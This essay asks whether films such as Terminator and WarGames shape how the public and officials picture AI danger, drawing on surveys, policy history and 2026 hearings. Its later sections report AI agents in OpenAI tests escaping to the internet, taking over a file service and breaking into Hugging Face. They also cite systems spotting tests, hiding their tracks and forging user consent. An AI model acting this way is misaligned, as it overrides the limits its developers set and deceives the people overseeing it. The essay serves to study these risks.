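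Some students thought that using AI had exposed the films' exaggerations, while others wondered what might come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently. In the UK government's regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, awareness and understanding of AI grew after chatbots became common, but so did the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society. They often described their feelings with words such as "scary" and "worry".

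Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each wave, so the waves may differ for reasons other than the use of AI, including three years of news coverage. They report that 50 students mentioned science fiction across the two waves but do not give a figure for each wave, so it is impossible to say how far the number fell.

Even so, the change resembles what ecologists find in prey that have met a new predator. But using a chatbot teaches people about a program that waits for questions, and the agents that caused trouble in 2026 acted for long periods without prompting. People who now picture ChatGPT instead of *Terminator* may have a more accurate idea of AI and still not expect it to act on its own.

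### What comes to mind first

Three larger surveys, all from before ChatGPT, asked people to describe AI briefly. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people from a British market research panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Brewer and colleagues analysed answers from 1,936 American adults, the same sample Bingaman and colleagues used to test pictures of smart speakers and film villains. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender.

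| Survey | What people had to do | Number of answers | Mentioned robots | Mentioned fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK | Describe AI to a friend | 622 | 25% | 2% |
| Brewer and colleagues, US | Give the first thing that comes to mind | 1,936 | 29% | 11% |
| Nader and colleagues, US | Describe AI in one word | 1,222 | 37% | 11% at most |

People mentioned robots more often when they had less room to answer. The samples and countries differ, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but it would fit with people using "robot" as a quick label for AI rather than holding a considered belief that AI is robotic. When Nader and colleagues asked directly whether people thought of AI as having a body, 51% said it depended on the context, 19% thought of it as disembodied and 16% as embodied. In the British survey, 42% of the descriptions were about computers doing things such as learning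 or making decisions.

The word "robot" does not always imply a threat, either. Nader and colleagues gave people a list of images of AI from entertainment, and 647 chose helpful robots, 527 chose killer robots and 382 chose a disembodied voice. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, only 35 of the 1,936 people mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned the end of the world or a machine takeover. Of the 14 people in the British survey who mentioned fiction, two named *The Terminator* and six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title contains the term they had to explain.

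These low figures are consistent with the 50 out of 60 students in Budapest, because people have many more chances to mention a film in a long conversation that asks them to describe a terrible future than in a text box that most fill with a few words. Together, the results suggest that nearly everyone can recall the picture of AI from films but few people think of it first.

Cave and colleagues warn that people who imagine AI with a body may worry about killer robots and overlook biased algorithms. They did not test this, but other surveys suggest that people overlook AI they cannot see. According to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, 90% of people in one survey knew that voice assistants use AI, but only a third associated it with online shopping, video streaming and social media. Respondents to a Polish poll most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or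 a self-driving car as examples of AI. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 77% counted digital assistants as AI, but only 47% counted recommendation systems.

This is the closest surveys come to measuring whether people notice AI, and the results fit the idea that people miss software working in the background. Films may not be the cause, since a speaker that answers questions is easy to notice, while online retailers have little reason to tell customers how their sites chose the products shown.

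### Films and the dangers people name

When Nader and colleagues asked what AI can do, 624 people (51%) chose replacing human jobs, 532 (44%) chose surveillance and 228 (19%) chose taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI can take over the world.

Nader and colleagues also compared 455 people who thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically with 175 who thought it does not. In the first group, 24% thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% in the second. Nader and colleagues report this link as significant, but a five-point difference between groups of these sizes has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so based on these figures it could easily be due to chance.

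The differences were larger for ordinary dangers. Of those who found the fiction realistic, 54% thought AI could replace jobs, compared with 69% of those who did not. For surveillance, the figures were 45% and 59%. Films may have drawn attention away from these dangers, but the people who found the fiction realistic were also more optimistic about AI in general, so they may have been enthusiasts who worry less. Even this group chose job losses more than twice as often as a takeover.

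One focus group member in the same study described a very different catastrophe, thinking it more likely that people would build an AI that was brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another, and that it would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. The group had just been shown clips from *Terminator 2* and a description of Skynet, so seeing a robot film did not prevent this person from imagining a program without malice. The participants were students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, some from the computer science department, and may have been unusually well prepared.

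Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as a danger, and they did not differ from other people in their support for AI or in how that support changed over time. By contrast, the devoted viewers in Young and Carpenter's survey were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

Science fiction viewing was related to support for AI only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers scored 2.89 on a 0-to-4 scale of support, compared with 2.30 for people who did not watch science fiction. Among people who ignored technology news, the scores were almost the same (2.40 and 2.33). But regular viewers who often talked about technology with friends and family scored only 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and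 colleagues suggest that the mostly positive news of the time made menacing films seem exaggerated, and that conversations focused on frightening films. These explanations are guesses, and the effect was small, with the combinations of habits explaining less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later support. People also estimated their own viewing.

Cave and colleagues asked about eight statements based on the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. The answers on the four fears were as follows.

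| Fear | What people read | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming redundant | People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| An uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Needing one another less | People prefer the company of AI | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Losing one's identity | AI enhances people's bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

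The statement about an uprising mentions neither robots nor hostility, so someone worried about software could agree with it as readily as a fan of *Terminator*. About a fifth of people in each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime, which is much sooner than the dates the Budapest students gave for their worst futures. The countries, ages and questions all differ, but one possible reason for the gap is that a robot war is easier to imagine as far off than the general idea that machines may become more powerful than people.

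In an earlier British survey by the Royal Society, people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease, according to *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017). Fiction may contribute to this, but a self-driving car could also injure the respondents themselves, while many people probably assume that police software targets someone else.

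### Polls since the summer of 2026

Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, British fears about AI centred on jobs. Bobby Duffy, co-author of a King's College London survey from May, said that people were watching AI with more fear than excitement and were concerned about jobs, particularly for young people (Euronews, 2026). One in five people in the survey thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*.

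American polls from September and October also show widespread worry about AI acting by itself. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity.

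The top fear in both the CBS and Quinnipiac results is of a person misusing AI, not of a robot or an agent acting alone. People already know this kind of threat from crime and war, so the fear would fit the archetype hypothesis even if nobody had ever made a film about AI.

These headline figures do not show whether software agents have replaced robots in people's minds. Someone who worries that "AI models will act on their own" may be picturing a program on a server or a metal skeleton. The 19% who thought in 2020 that AI could take over the world also cannot be compared with these figures, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

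An interview that accompanied another poll shows how the pictures can coexist. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job by running day and night along I-35. He also brought up *Terminator*, where robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The trucks he feared are physical machines, like the film's robots, but he feared them as competitors for work.

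A pollster could find out more by repeating Brewer and colleagues' question about what first comes to mind when people think of AI. Even a poll of 1,000 people would very probably detect a fall in mentions of robots from 29% to 23%. A second open question, about what people picture when they think of AI causing harm, would distinguish their image of danger from what they associate with AI in general.

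The polls count against the idea that most people dismiss warnings about AI as science fiction. In the poll behind the Los Angeles Times article, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But that summer, respondents could read about agents that had escaped from a test, and 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown. More people might have laughed at the same warning in 2021, when there had been no such incident.

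### Officials

Researchers do not seem to have asked legislators or civil servants the same open questions. Schiff and Schiff measured whether American state legislators engaged with emails about AI, but not what the emails made them imagine. The nearest evidence concerns people in the industry. Vicsek and Pinter report that Feher and Veres found that members of Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Coalition also mentioned science fiction when they discussed possible negative futures.

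The public surveys give some hints about officials. In the British survey, 48% of men had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 39% of women. So had 47% of people with higher incomes and more education, compared with 39% of the rest. Nader and colleagues found that men and more educated people were also more optimistic about AI. If senior officials resemble other educated people, they probably know the story of a machine takeover better than the average citizen and worry about it less, which would make it easy for them to dismiss a warning that sounds like a film. This is only a guess, because officials also read briefings and talk to specialists.

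Asking officials where their ideas about AI danger come from would help, but the eight students in Budapest who denied any influence show why the officials' answers would not be enough. A more useful survey would ask officials to describe the AI incident they think is most likely in the next year, then compare their answers with what their departments have spent money preparing for.

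## How fiction has entered law and policy

Until somebody asks officials what they picture, the best evidence is what they have said in public and what they have signed. Since 1983, presidents, generals and parliamentarians have brought films and novels into decisions about machines. A story can widen officials' attention by leading them to investigate a danger they had ignored, or narrow it if they prepare for the version in the story and neglect the others. The claim about institutions needs to be more limited, and in the best-documented case the story mostly widened officials' attention.

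### Reagan and *WarGames*

On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about missiles and arms talks with cabinet members, military chiefs and sixteen members of Congress, he put down his notes and began to describe the plot. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, some of the legislators suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

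After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security, on 17 September 1984. The White House directive, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), put a group of cabinet members in charge of protecting government systems that handled sensitive information. It also made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, responsible for much of the practical work.

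*WarGames* contains two dangers, the teenager's break-in and the computer that can't tell a war from a game. NSDD-145 deals only with the break-in, naming foreign states, terrorists and criminals as possible intruders. The film's computer resembles a software agent, but the directive has no provision for a computer that does harm while pursuing the goal it was given.

Other people who saw the film, or heard about it in advance, did notice the danger posed by the machine. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen, meaning a computer malfunction leading to nuclear disaster. When the screenwriters toured NORAD, the air defence command where the film is set, the general in charge told them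 he loved their message about keeping humans in the loop. He complained that the Defense Department was always trying to remove humans to save time. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero, believes the film led the military to put more people back in the loop, but he gives no evidence.

The directive may have covered only intruders partly because the NSA, whose job was spying on other countries' communications, prepared the first draft. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, a version from September 1983, doesn't name any attacker and extends protection to information that bears on the rights and privacy of Americans. A year later the emphasis had moved to "the hostile intelligence threat". If a preconceived idea of the attacker narrowed the officials' view, it was probably the foreign spy they already knew from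 their work. *WarGames* had much less influence on the wording.

Whether the film caused the directive at all is a separate matter, because several things were already happening.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warns that a skilled intruder could break into a shared network and roam through it |
| November 1977 | The Carter administration issues PD-24, a directive on protecting telecommunications |
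| September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a bill against computer crime |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets for the first time to rewrite PD-24 |
| September and October 1983 | Another House subcommittee holds hearings on computer security |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

The working group met within twelve weeks of Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account. A CIA routing sheet attached to the September draft describes the group's task as revising the 1977 policy, PD-24, and doesn't mention a film, though one wouldn't expect a routing sheet to. It also notes that adding computers to a policy on telecommunications "significantly changes" its scope, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial. Reagan had asked about computers. Most likely, PD-24 would have been revised anyway, and his question made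 the revision come sooner and cover more.

The film also passed on a warning from Ware, who had been advising the government on computer security for years. The screenwriters came to his office because they were unsure whether a boy could really telephone a military computer. He told them that the line was supposed to be closed, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. In 1967, the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had found Ware's paper annoying and asked that his team not be given a security requirement. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed for the oral history, concludes that making a Hollywood film was a more effective way to get the Pentagon's attention.

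Reagan's question about WarGames led officials to investigate a threat that might have been dismissed as science fiction. The legislators who hid their smiles thought the plot was silly, but General Vessey could check it. He passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, and the answer came back within a week. The film mattered because it reached a president who could order an inquiry, and because people inside the government already knew the facts. If nobody had studied the danger, the president might have got a reassuring answer.

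The attention did not last. Congressional auditors called the directive a positive step in the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), but civil libertarians objected to an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers, and Congress took that power away. Kaplan writes that when real intrusions revived the subject in the Clinton years, senior officials who had forgotten the directive or never heard of it were shocked at how vulnerable the country was. A film can alert one group of officials to a danger, but their successors may never have considered it.

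### The teenage hacker in Congress

Legislators drew on *WarGames* too. According to Bankston, members of Congress showed clips from it in committee hearings and called it a realistic picture of the threat they were legislating against. In 1984 they passed the first federal law against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American anti-hacking statute.

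Here again, the film added to an effort already under way. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records the hearing listed in the table, which took place nine months before the film opened. The 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers, had also broken into around a dozen real systems, including one at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. One of them, who looked like the film's hero, was in the news at the same time as the film. According to Discover's *The Story of the 414s*, the media frenzy over the group also alerted legislators.

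Legislators had few figures to weigh against such a vivid example. In October 1983 John G. Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became chief justice of the United States, reviewed the testimony that an FBI official was about to give to Congress. Roberts (1983) noted that the official made clear that the bureau had no accurate statistics on computer crime.

*WarGames* seems to have narrowed people's view of computer threats to some extent outside government, where the press may have been looking for hackers like the boy in the film. After taking evidence for three days in the autumn hearings, the House subcommittee concluded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that media attention "consistently focuses" on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. It recommended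 stricter clearance for federal workers who handled sensitive data.

The film's stereotype of the hacker outlasted the committee. Bankston traces what he calls the common archetype, a loner in a hoodie, to *WarGames*, and thinks it partly accurate and partly a slur. The stereotype matters to the claim about institutions because it is human. If *WarGames* left security staff with a picture of an intruder, it is the boy at the keyboard, and someone who pictures a boy will ask who he is and what he wants. Those questions don't help when the intruder is a program, even though the film itself includes one.

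### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on robots. The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens its recitals with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots, and states that people who imagined intelligent machines mostly pictured androids with human features. The adopted resolution kept this opening.

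The resolution also refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In his stories from 1942 onwards, a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, treats the laws as an early example of ethics in robotics. The Parliament took the view that they apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn them into computer code.

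According to its summary, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) covers "robots, bots, androids and other manifestations" of AI, a description that includes software. But the features it lists for a "smart robot" in future legislation include at least a minor physical support, so a program that copies itself from one rented server to another would hardly qualify. The annex includes a model licence under which designers should build in obvious ways of switching the robot off. That is a good rule for a factory machine, but an off switch is a suboptimal defence against a program that runs in many places at once.

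Fiction may have supplied the resolution's opening paragraph, but its focus on physical objects probably comes from product law. The first law it cites is the 1985 directive on product liability, which decides who pays when a defective product injures somebody. Lawyers working from that directive would start with physical objects whatever fiction they had read. The vote also suggests that jobs, the danger members of the public name most often, were not a priority for members. The reference to Frankenstein stayed in, but SCL reports that the majority refused to include the rapporteur's concerns about the effect of robots on the workforce.

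When the EU passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, its definition of an AI system no longer mentioned a body. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A delivery robot can meet this definition, and so can a program that only sends commands to other computers. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, defined an AI system as a kind of software.

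If the resolution narrowed officials' attention at all, it therefore did so only in one document with no legal force. It may even have helped to put AI on the agenda, since it called for a European agency with technical and ethical expertise. Nothing suggests that the image of a robot survived seven years of drafting and caused a gap in the Act. Where the Act fits agents badly, the more likely reason is its fixed risk classes, which Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise and which have nothing to do with robots.

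### Who brought the Terminator into the weapons debate

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots seems to be the clearest case of activists using films to frighten officials. Charli Carpenter, whose survey found that the phrase "killer robots" made little difference to public opinion, interviewed the campaign's leading advocates and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She did this because scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and policy but rarely investigated it.

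In *Friday Nerd Blegging* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), Carpenter wrote that the media and independent bloggers did more of the "sci-fi framing" than the campaign's own organisations. The headlines she cites in her article support this. *The Economist* ran "Terminator or Robocop?" in 2013, and a *Wall Street Journal* blog joked about the 2014 United Nations talks by referring to Judgment Day, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But campaigners also referred to science fiction. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece on the campaign's website in February 2014 arguing that *RoboCop* hit the right messages. Three months later she wrote for Human Rights Watch that science fiction might become reality.

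Some of the references came from people who knew the law very well. Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made a *Terminator* video in a private capacity and posted it on the legal blog Lawfare in January 2013, during a technical argument about who should bear the burden of proof. His view of the laws of war clearly did not come from the films. By July, President Obama had nominated him as an assistant secretary of state.

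To make sense of such cases Carpenter borrows a list of effects from two scholars of international relations, Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann:

- A story can determine a policy, when decision-makers know too little about an issue and fiction fills the gap.
- It can inform them, by adding to the loose general knowledge they bring to any subject.
- It can enable a policy, by lending it a striking metaphor.
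- It can naturalise an idea, so that people are readier to accept it.

She admits that she can't see how a researcher would tell the last two apart. She also suggests a possibility missing from the list, that jokes about films make arguments less tense between people who disagree about matters of life and death and help them keep feeling like members of one group.

Only the determining effect would support the claim about institutions, and it depends on policymakers' ignorance. Malinowski's video had at most an enabling effect and was partly a joke. Reagan did lack the knowledge, but he asked someone who had it. This suggests a rough rule for the other cases, that a story is dangerous when policymakers have no expert like Latham available or don't think to ask one.

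The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, before the campaign was launched. Governments later discussed limits on such weapons under a UN convention, and *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay from the Estonian research centre ICDS, credits public-interest groups with starting that debate. The campaign thus led more governments to examine the problem than would otherwise have done so, and its films did no obvious harm.

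### The "Terminator conundrum"

Military officials began to refer to the same films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what the United States should do about machines that run on AI and can kill people. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, wondered how to respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly. In Britain, the head of the air force, Sir Andrew Pulford, had already said that a world like *Terminator 2*, in which machines make their own decisions, was undoubtedly coming.

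Ian Reynolds (2023) collected the American examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argues that they do harm. In his view, officials who talk about Terminators draw attention away from the more mundane uses of AI that are already changing how wars are fought, such as sorting intelligence, suggesting targets and running cyber operations. He thinks the talk also invites an arms race, because no side wants to be the one without such weapons. He points to Project Maven, a Pentagon data-analysis programme that looks nothing like the Terminator films but still affects who gets killed.

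The Israeli system Lavender uses machine learning to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, according to an Associated Press report on WTOP. The Israeli military says that analysts examine potential targets independently, together with senior officers. The answer to Selva's question, whether the machine kills on its own, is therefore no. The worry about Lavender is how much a tired analyst defers to its scores, and the *Terminator* films do not help people think about that.

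But Selva's questions are better than his label. He asked how anyone would know what was in the machine's mind, and what would happen when adversaries used the technology. Neither question depends on the machine being a robot, and people who study software agents constantly ask the first one. Work's remark also concerns a property of software, the speed of decisions. Both quotations would lose very little without the word "Terminator". In Carpenter's terms, the metaphor is enabling because it helps an official hold a room's attention.

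Reynolds also shows that people who want more AI have their claims dismissed as science fiction. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, testifying to Congress on military AI, complained that for anybody who hadn't used the technology, "it's science fiction", and said that people had to believe it was real. Officials who warn about AI and officials who want to buy it therefore face the same difficulty, and both solve it as Shanahan proposed, by demonstrating that the technology works.

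This evidence doesn't show whether the debate would have gone differently without the films. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by ICDS whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had not made *The Terminator*. He doesn't claim to know, but Young and Carpenter's survey gives some reason to think people would still fear them.

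### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David that year. The film's villain, the Entity, is a program that forges voices and hides in intelligence networks. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before the film, he had plenty more to worry about after it.

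Reed claimed very little, and the dates rule out the stronger claim that the film led to the executive order. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July, when seven companies made voluntary safety promises, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Even if Biden had seen the film on opening night, nine days was not long enough for it to start that process.

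The Mission: Impossible film could still have affected how much Biden cared about AI, or what he asked his staff to include in the order. The order deals with labelling AI-generated content, and the film's AI villain, the Entity, specialises in forgery. But Reed's explanation was simpler. He said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard a machine clone a voice from a few seconds of recording. Those examples were enough to show Biden the problem without the film.

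If watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* had any effect on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, it was probably useful, since the film showed him a threat without a body. The order's main requirement for developers was to report safety test results for their most powerful models, which are programs, not robots. The film's AI, the Entity, is a poor guide in other ways. It schemes like a human mastermind, and nothing in the order suggests that officials expected an AI to do that.

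### What Congress heard in 2026

By 2026 legislators had real incidents to discuss, and the most prominent warnings they heard were about software. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. He used to forecast AI at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The danger he described was a workforce of programs (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He told the senators that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that companies that automate their own research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. Human managers, he said, will understand the swarms' work only through explanations written by AI.

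Kokotajlo's main fear was that people would fail to notice the danger. He said that AI systems increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, and that researchers are losing the ability to follow a system's reasoning by reading it. Systems that hack well may also be able to cover their tracks. The archetype claim predicts the same failure, but with a different cause. In Kokotajlo's account, an official misses the danger because the evidence is missing or false, and would miss it even without ever having seen a film.

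Kokotajlo did use one film. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent six days on the premises. Kokotajlo joked that this was like investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park while the management refuses to discuss the other dinosaurs that escaped. The joke was about the park's owners. It illustrated for senators what an inspector should be allowed to ask, not what an AI looks like, and it accompanied a proposal for more transparency.

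Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate floor speech on 2 December, after Anthropic announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models. He warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, a common plot in films. His examples, as reported by Common Dreams (2026), were more ordinary. He pointed to recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email and to break-ins by "rogue" agents, then asked what would happen to a manufacturer whose toys killed children or a restaurant whose food made its customers ill.

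Those comparisons are used where speakers might have cited *Terminator*, and they steer listeners towards a different remedy. A killer robot makes people think of fighting it or switching it off, while a bad restaurant makes them think of an inspector who can shut the kitchen. Sanders's bill would ban systems that surpass human abilities and pause work on other advanced ones until safety rules exist. It is aimed at companies and what they build, whether or not a system has a physical body.

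Opponents of regulation, rather than the researchers warning about AI, brought up robots. The columnist Steven Greenhut answered the warnings of departing AI researchers in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had resigned and written that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all". Greenhut reports a colleague's estimate of the odds as the chance that robots will destroy the human race. He later remarks that the robots won't care about new state laws on chatbots.

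But his column also describes a British study that logged 1,664 incidents of AI systems slipping out of control in 2026, including one in which a system inserted fake messages from its user to make it seem the user had consented. He says it reads like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware, and he remembers that nobody in the films can pull the plug because there isn't a single plug. He uses the film to recognise the real behaviour and finds it alarming, yet he tells his readers to relax.

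The writer opposes regulation because legislators can't modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so he doubts they could control systems that baffle their own makers. That is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on fiction. The Terminator provides only the headline and the tone. This is weak evidence that he dismissed the warning because it resembled fiction, and rather better evidence that a writer who has already decided against a policy finds the resemblance useful.

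### Why the remembered cases are a biased sample

People retell the story of Reagan and *WarGames* because it involves a film. Most computer-security directives began with a memo, and historians and journalists rarely write about those. A collection of famous cases will therefore make fiction look more influential than it is.

This error can be large. Suppose that officials make 1,000 decisions about technology, that a film changes 10 of them, and that somebody mentions a film in passing in another 90. If journalists retell half of the cases where the film mattered and a tenth of the passing mentions, they will publish 14 stories, 5 of them true examples of influence. A reader would conclude that films change about a third of such decisions, when the real figure is 1%. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones produce the same kind of gap.

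Accounts of fiction's influence on policy mention only a handful of the films Reagan watched. Weinberg says that the Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights from their first weekend there, which must have come to a few hundred over eight years. He denies that films influenced Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union or to nuclear weapons, because Reagan had formed those opinions long before he saw them. As a loyal former aide, Weinberg has a reason to say so. The screenwriter, the hacker and Bankston, who once chose *WarGames* as the favourite film he wanted to write about, also have reasons to make the film's influence sound large.

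A second bias works in the opposite direction. An official whose idea of a dangerous machine comes entirely from films may never mention a film, or even realise where the idea came from, and his decisions would then be missing from any collection of film references.

The most damaging gap in the evidence for the claim about institutions is that nearly all the recorded cases show people acting. Reagan asked a question, the Parliament passed a resolution and Biden signed an order. The claim is that officials fail to act when nothing in front of them looks like a robot, and such failures are rarely recorded. The ecologists' samples have the same gap, since they lack the prey that died out.

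None of the writers discussed here counted film references in hearings and debates, which would correct part of this. Reynolds quotes only a few officials. Jacquelin Schneider, a specialist on autonomous weapons, complains that no article on military AI can do without *WarGames*, *Terminator* or *Star Trek*, but she did not measure how often they appear. Kokotajlo and Sanders are two speakers out of hundreds, and they stand out because they are unusually worried.

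To test whether fiction narrows officials' attention, a researcher would have to choose hearings by date and subject, without knowing whether anyone mentioned a film. For each speaker who described a danger from AI, she would record whether the machine had a body, whether it was hostile, and whether the speaker named a film to explain the danger, dismiss it or make a joke. Then she could compare what the speakers proposed. If fiction does narrow attention, speakers who explain the danger through films should ask more often for rules about robots and weapons, and less often for access to logs, limits on what agents may do, or outside inspection. She would have to compare members of the same committee, because legislators on a defence committee hear more about weapons and may also make more jokes about Terminators.

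## Real AI agent incidents in 2026: who noticed, and what they took them for

Hearings and speeches mostly record officials who acted, so they are poor evidence about threats that people missed. The incidents of 2026 are a better test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. If films make institutions miss software agents, staff at both companies should have been slow to realise that a program was responsible. Hugging Face attributed the break-in to an AI agent within days, but OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were its own.

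Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Episode | First known unauthorised act | Who noticed, and when | What they first took it for | Reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in OpenAI's tests get onto the internet | A failed attempt on 8 May; success by 26 May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | None specific to this team |
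| Agents take control of a shared OpenAI file service | 26 June | A monitoring tool on 27 June; responders again on 5 July | A hacking test that could carry on; then a serious breach of the service | Leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered |
| The break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July | An AI-assisted alarm system, early in the week of 13 July | An autonomous agent working for an unknown attacker | None |
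| The break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July | Security staff, on 20 July | An attack on a company whose services OpenAI used | Weak monitoring of research runs and unclear responsibility |

### How Hugging Face recognised an agent

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the model flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. It was screening for unusual activity in general, not for AI. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The log showed many thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments, which would be hard to attribute to one person at a keyboard.

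Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Its staff therefore had a template for the intruder, which they credited to forecasts from their own industry. The archetype hypothesis may be right that people need a template but wrong about where a security team gets one.

Their template was partly wrong. Hugging Face suggested that the agents ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or on an open model with no restrictions. Both guesses imply that a person had decided to attack. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, came closer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he said at the time that the attack appeared to have come from a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The disclosure doesn't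 mention this suspicion.

The wrong guesses in the disclosure did Hugging Face little harm. It closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to the police. These steps made sense no matter who had sent the agents.

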